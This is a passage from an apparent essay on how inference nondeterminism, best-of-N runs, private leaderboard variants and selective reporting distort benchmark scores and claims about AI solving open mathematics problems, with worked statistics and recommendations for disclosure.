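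If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, a 1,000-token answer would have an 85% chance of at least one change. Reasoning models often write far more than 1,000 tokens.

The effect on scores can be large when a benchmark is small. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, the score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, about the same as the percentage of heads in 30 fair coin flips (9.1 points). On the 500 problems of MATH500, the model's score varied by only about one point.

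Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed all the variation on the AIME, because the rounding errors are thousands of times smaller. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found no changed tokens in 32-bit, but they estimate that it roughly doubles the memory and computation needed. Another option is to use routines that keep the order of additions fixed. In a test by Thinking Machines, generating 1,000 short responses took 42 seconds with such routines and 26 without. Some of the software that providers use to run models has begun to include them, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). However, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that they don't guarantee the same answer on a different type of processor.

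Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models to prefer their top token more clearly, so that changing the batch size would change fewer answers. The share of answers to school word problems that differed between batch sizes fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

They also found that a quick check for identical answers can mislead. With 512-token texts, batching did not change their model's calculations at any batch size they tried. With 384-token texts and a batch size of eight, it slightly changed more than half of the steps. Someone who tested only the longer texts would have wrongly concluded that the system was repeatable.

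A model can give the same answer every time and still be unreliable. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always correctly answers the half of the questions on which its success probability was above 50%, and always gets the rest wrong. The average score is 50% either way, but pass^8 rises from 11% to 50%.

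## How reporting only the successes overstates robustness

A benchmark score includes failures as well as successes. But many of the best-known examples of what language models can do are single successes that someone chose to show, and readers often can't tell how many failed attempts came before each one.

### What a selected success is evidence for

A success might be evidence that a model can produce a certain result or that it usually does, and robustness depends on what it usually does. *About FrontierMath* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes recent AI results in mathematics as an "existence proof", which shows only that a model can do something. Gwern's argument that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge also concerns only what a model can do.

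Consider again a general procedure that is right on 98% of fresh items and a narrow one that is right on 20%. A success on one item, chosen in advance, is 4.9 times as likely under the general procedure. Now suppose someone tries 20 fresh items and shows only the best result. The chance that the narrow procedure produces at least one success is

$$1 - 0.8^{20} = 98.8\%$$

The general procedure would almost certainly produce one too, so the success hardly favours either.

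| Items tried | Chance that the narrow procedure succeeds at least once | Likelihood ratio for the success shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.9 |
| 3 | 49% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 99% | 1.01 |

If the same person also reports that the other 19 attempts failed, we can practically rule out the general procedure, which would almost never fail that often.

The chance of guessing a 20-digit product was about one in $10^{15}$, so even a million guesses would have only a one-in-a-billion chance of including the right answer. A correct product that the model hasn't seen before is therefore good evidence that the model can multiply, however many attempts it took, but poor evidence that it usually multiplies correctly. A model that gets only 1% of such products right has a more than 99% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts.

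### Choosing attempts and prompts

Users of GPT-3 could easily select successes without meaning to. The online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* describes how this happened in casual use, particularly in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Users could undo a dull response and try again until they got a good one. They were more likely to share interesting transcripts than boring ones, and readers passed on the most interesting of those. One participant points out that the game didn't save the discarded responses, so even a complete transcript showed only the impressive version.

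Selection can happen even if each person tries only once. Suppose 100 people each ask a model one hard question, the model answers five correctly, and only the five people who got correct answers post them. Readers see five successes and no failures, even though everyone who posted was honest.

People can also be selective about which prompts they report. A user of the forum LessWrong claimed that GPT-3 could often tell sensible questions from nonsense if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis wrote a new prompt that included examples and allowed the answer "I don't know", then published every question tried with it. GPT-3 labeled some meaningful questions as nonsense and answered "I don't know" to many easy ones, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. It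 seemed to do better than chance, but it wasn't reliable.

If a prompt was chosen because it worked on a few questions, we need to test it on questions that played no part in the choice. Davis did this, but picked unusual questions to test a suspicion. The results are good evidence that the prompt sometimes fails, but weak evidence of how often it works on ordinary questions.

### The best of several runs

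Testers can also run a whole benchmark several times and report the best score. Suppose a benchmark has 30 questions, as the AIME does, and a model has a 70% chance of getting each one right. The standard deviation of its score on a single run is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{30}} = 8.4 \text{ points}$$

The best of $N$ runs will average roughly $70 + a_N\sigma$, where $a_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

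| Runs | $a_N$ | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 80% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 83% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 86% |

The bell curve is an approximation, and the exact average for the best of ten runs is slightly lower, at 82.4%. A single run has an 8% chance of reaching 25 correct answers out of 30, while the best of ten runs has a 55% chance. The best of this model's ten runs would usually outscore a single run of a better model that has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly.

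On a real benchmark, reporting only the best run usually raises the score less than it would if all the questions were equally hard, because questions that a model always or never solves add no variation. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 AIME with ten random seeds. It averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, compared with 8.3 points if all the questions had been equally hard. Even so, the best of ten such runs would average about 36%.

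An increase of that size could be mistaken for the effect of a new training method. Several teams had published results from training this DeepSeek model further with reinforcement learning. One reported gains of 10 to 15% for its Open-RS models on several benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the three Open-RS models with ten seeds each. The models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on the 2024 AIME, and the researchers found no statistically significant improvement over the original model.

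This doesn't show that the developers picked their best run, because they may have used different settings or done only one run and got lucky. Selection can also happen between teams. If ten teams each test a useless method once, and only the team with the highest score writes a paper, the published score will be inflated as much, on average, as the best of ten runs by one team. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the published record in this field as "the small fraction of runs that worked".

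Some gains held up in the retest. DeepScaleR, another version of the same model, averaged 37.0%, about three standard errors above the original. Hochlehnert and colleagues also argue that the improvements from recent methods fall within the range of the original model's scores. That comparison is too harsh on these methods if it compares averages with single runs, because an average over ten runs varies only about a third as much as one run.

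Testers also choose the settings. Across nine models, changing the temperature changed scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computer clusters changed them by up to 8. The original papers used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and averaged scores over 1 to 64 runs.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least ten seeds on small benchmarks and reporting both the average and the standard deviation. They also recommend finding the best temperature for each model. This is fair to models that need different settings, but if the tester chooses the temperature on the benchmark itself, the reported score is again partly selected for being high. Suppose temperature made no difference to the DeepSeek model, and a tester tried 11 temperatures with one run at each. The best of the 11 scores would be about 7.6 points too high on average. With ten runs at each temperature,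 the excess would be about 2.4 points. Choosing the temperature on a separate set of questions would remove this excess.

### Privately tested versions of a model

Companies usually have several candidate versions of a model before they release one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how this affected Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses. The ratings reflect users' preferences, which depend on more than reasoning, but the same problem would arise on a reasoning benchmark.

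"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta tested at least 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The paper found no private versions from academic laboratories.

To see how much ratings could differ by chance alone, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the 17-point gap. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

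If the margins are 95% intervals, the standard deviation of a rating is about 11 points, and the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would be rated about 21 points too high on average. Versions that really differ would have a wider spread of ratings, but some of the extra gain from choosing the best would be real, and a company that releases that version gives its users a better model. The leaderboard is misleading to the extent that luck raised the winning score, or if the company releases a different version from the one that earned it. Singh and colleagues note that the site did not guarantee that the released version was the one tested.

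Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained. Their simulations don't establish the size of the gain either, because the paper reports them inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. The paper also discloses that many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The experiment with identical copies is still convincing, because the effect follows from simple statistics. The researchers want the site to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once.

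### Many attempts beside one

Comparisons between models are also unfair if one model has had more attempts than the others. The logic-grid results for o1, for example, were the best of three runs. Extra attempts can make a large difference on hard problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 open problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt per problem to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt.

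OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts at most of the problems, many with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, it solved five problems (7%). Comparing 7% with 0% would be unfair because the other models had only one attempt at each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore report the extra attempts separately and state that they are not a benchmark score.

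The researchers applied the spending limit strictly too. In the main test, GPT-6 Astra disproved a 1931 conjecture about sums, but the attempt cost $405. This exceeded the limit, which was possible because their software assumed lower prices than OpenAI later charged. They left that result out of the 3%.

### When a checker picks out the success

Reporting only the successes isn't misleading if the system can identify them itself. The proof checker Lean, for example, can verify a proof of a conjecture that nobody has proved or disproved before. If a model makes 100 attempts and Lean accepts one, the model and the checker together have solved the problem. This differs from making 100 attempts at an exam question and having an examiner use the answer key to pick the correct one, because a user with a new question has no answer key.

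With a checker, the failed attempts matter mainly as a cost. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that GPT-6 Astra would cost roughly $10,000 per problem solved, at $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five different problems, or more than $44,000 per problem. The successful attempts alone cost between $47 and $1,384 each.

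Reports sometimes give only the cost of successful attempts. *h1* (2026), which describes a system for proving theorems, does this, following an earlier paper. On one Erdős problem, all 16 attempts ended in software errors, so the cost of a successful attempt was undefined, even though the failures used computing time. The success rates in *h1* do include every attempt.

A model that needs many attempts can still be very useful, but we shouldn't expect it to succeed next time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the five problems in every attempt, disproving one conjecture six times and proving another four times. It solved the 1931 problem in two of four attempts, and the remaining two problems in one of three.

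The rates for those last three problems are probably too high, because we included only problems that the model solved at least once. Suppose a model has a true success probability of 10% on each of many problems and attempts each one three times. It will fail all three attempts on most of them, and those will be counted as unsolved. On the rest, its observed success rate will average 37%. Of the problems that GPT-6 Astra never solved, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each, for a total of 172. Since all of these attempts failed, the average success rate on these problems is probably below 2%, though the rate on any one of them could be much higher.

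### How often AI solves open mathematics problems

The extra attempts on the Erdős problems are unusually well documented. Tao (2026) complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that "successes are announced and failures are not". Announcements often omit the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing cost and how much of the answer was already in the literature.

In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI describes the ten results it published in August 2026 as a selection. The blogger Willison (2026) reported that each had cost less than $2,000, but noted that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems and failed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. If one problem in ten was solved,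 the cost per result, including failed attempts, would be up to $20,000.

In October, OpenAI released a much larger set of results and did say how many problems it had attempted, which the Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) puts at approximately 4,000. The release covered 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, which is about 6% of all the problems attempted. Another 27% were solutions to special cases. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days, and 14 others needed repairs.

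Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This makes the success rate more impressive than if the model had needed thousands of attempts per problem. But a result from one prompt can still be the best of several separate tries, so we also need to know how many tries each problem got.

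Other projects have published totals too:

| System and problems | Problems tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia, problems listed as open on an Erdős website | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, formal statements of Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, selected Erdős problems, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, the same problems, all attempts | 68 | 5 | 7.4% |
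| OpenAI's October release, full solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
| First Proof, second set, four systems together | 10 | 7 | 70% |

These rates can't rank the systems, because the problems differed enormously in difficulty. The figure for Aletheia comes from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that another figure cited for the same study, 13 out of 700, includes solutions that were already in the literature, and that nobody had independently checked whether all 700 problems were open. One Erdős problem that a model "solved" in early 2026 turned out to be from a 2012 Chinese contest for selecting the national olympiad team. The nine statements that AlphaProof Nexus resolved included parts and variants of the same problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems as unambiguously resolved.

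First Proof used research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, so every problem was known to have a fairly short proof. The 70% also includes every problem for which any of the four systems received a passing grade from a referee, so no single system's rate can be higher, and each may be well below it.

Published papers give a very different impression from all these totals except First Proof's. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) examined papers whose authors used AI substantially and found 717 mentions of named open problems, of which only 103 (14%) remained open. In OpenAI's October run, about 91% of the problems yielded no published result. Human mathematicians contributed to many of the papers, which must explain some of the difference, but people also rarely write papers about problems they failed to solve.

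### When people select the failures

Selective reporting can also make a model look worse. If the general procedure is right 98% of the time, a failure on one item chosen in advance favours the narrow procedure by 40 to 1. But if someone tries 200 items and posts only a failure, the general procedure has a 98% chance of failing at least once, so the posted failure is almost no evidence against it. A popular model answers far more than 200 questions a day, so its users will find many failures to post even if it is rarely wrong.

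In the GPT-3 discussion, one participant argues that critics share bad responses even more eagerly than enthusiasts share good ones. The example is Kevin Lacker's questions to GPT-3, which several well-known publications cited as proof of its stupidity. The participant thinks this conclusion was wrong and that a poor prompt can hide an ability almost completely. At temperature 0, if the most likely answer to a prompt is wrong, the model will keep giving it, even if other settings would nearly always produce the right one.

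The participant gives no measurements, and Davis's experiment supports a more moderate view. Allowing GPT-3 to reject nonsense helped it separate sensible questions from silly ones, but it still made many mistakes. Flaws in a prompt can explain some notorious failures, but fixing them does not show that the model was reliable.

Tests built from failures have a similar bias. Kelly and colleagues, for example, built Humanity's First Exam by keeping only easy questions that some model had failed. The bias is worst when all the failures come from one model. Suppose two equally good models each always fail 10% of questions, and their weaknesses are unrelated. On a test made up of the first model's failures, that model scores 0% and the other scores 90%. If the first model's failures had instead been random, it would also score about 90% on a retake. Repeating the test therefore corrects for bad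 luck, but not for choosing questions that favor the other model.

The Erdős benchmark is also harder than the full list of Erdős problems. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures from problems still open in August 2026, after AI systems had solved several others, including the famous unit distance problem. Bloom also looked for the most difficult and interesting of the open problems. The 3% score fairly measures how GPT-6 Astra did on these problems under these limits, but it underestimates the share of Erdős's problems that AI can solve.

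### What a report needs to disclose

A reader can correct for selection only by knowing what the tester selected from. Different details allow different corrections:

| What the report gives | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|
| The number of attempts and successes on each item | The success probability, pass@k and pass^k |
| Every item tried, and how the tester chose them | Which other problems the success rate is likely to apply to |
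| How many prompts, settings, runs and model versions the tester tried | How much of the best score could be luck |
| The attempts left out, and why | The highest and lowest scores the data allow |
| The total cost, including failed attempts | The cost of each success |

Scores can depend on whether a report counts attempts that end in technical errors. *h1* counted them as failures, so the score of 0 out of 16 it reports on one Erdős problem may reflect software problems more than mathematical ability. Adamczewski and Bloom left out extra attempts that infrastructure faults cut short. Excluding errors can overstate a system's ability if harder problems cause more of them, while counting them as failures can understate it. Filtering out puzzle attempts in the wrong format, as Apple did, creates the same problem. If a report gives the number of affected attempts, readers can calculate the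 score both ways.

For research problems, Tao's list also includes human help and earlier literature. Readers need the prompts and any hints to know what the model did by itself, but Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the results in OpenAI's October release.

Testers can avoid much of the problem by fixing the items, the number of attempts and the budget before they start, then reporting every result. OpenAI came close to this with the first set of First Proof problems, which other people had chosen. It published its proof attempts in February 2026 and considered at least five of the ten likely to be correct (*first proof submissions*, 2026). Reporting five out of ten is less striking than reporting only that five research problems were solved, but it gives mathematicians a much better idea of how far to trust the model's next proof.

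For examples that spread online, nobody can fix the number of attempts in advance or find out how many other people tried the same thing. But if a posted success or failure includes the exact prompt, model version and settings, anyone can run the prompt another 20 times and count the successes.
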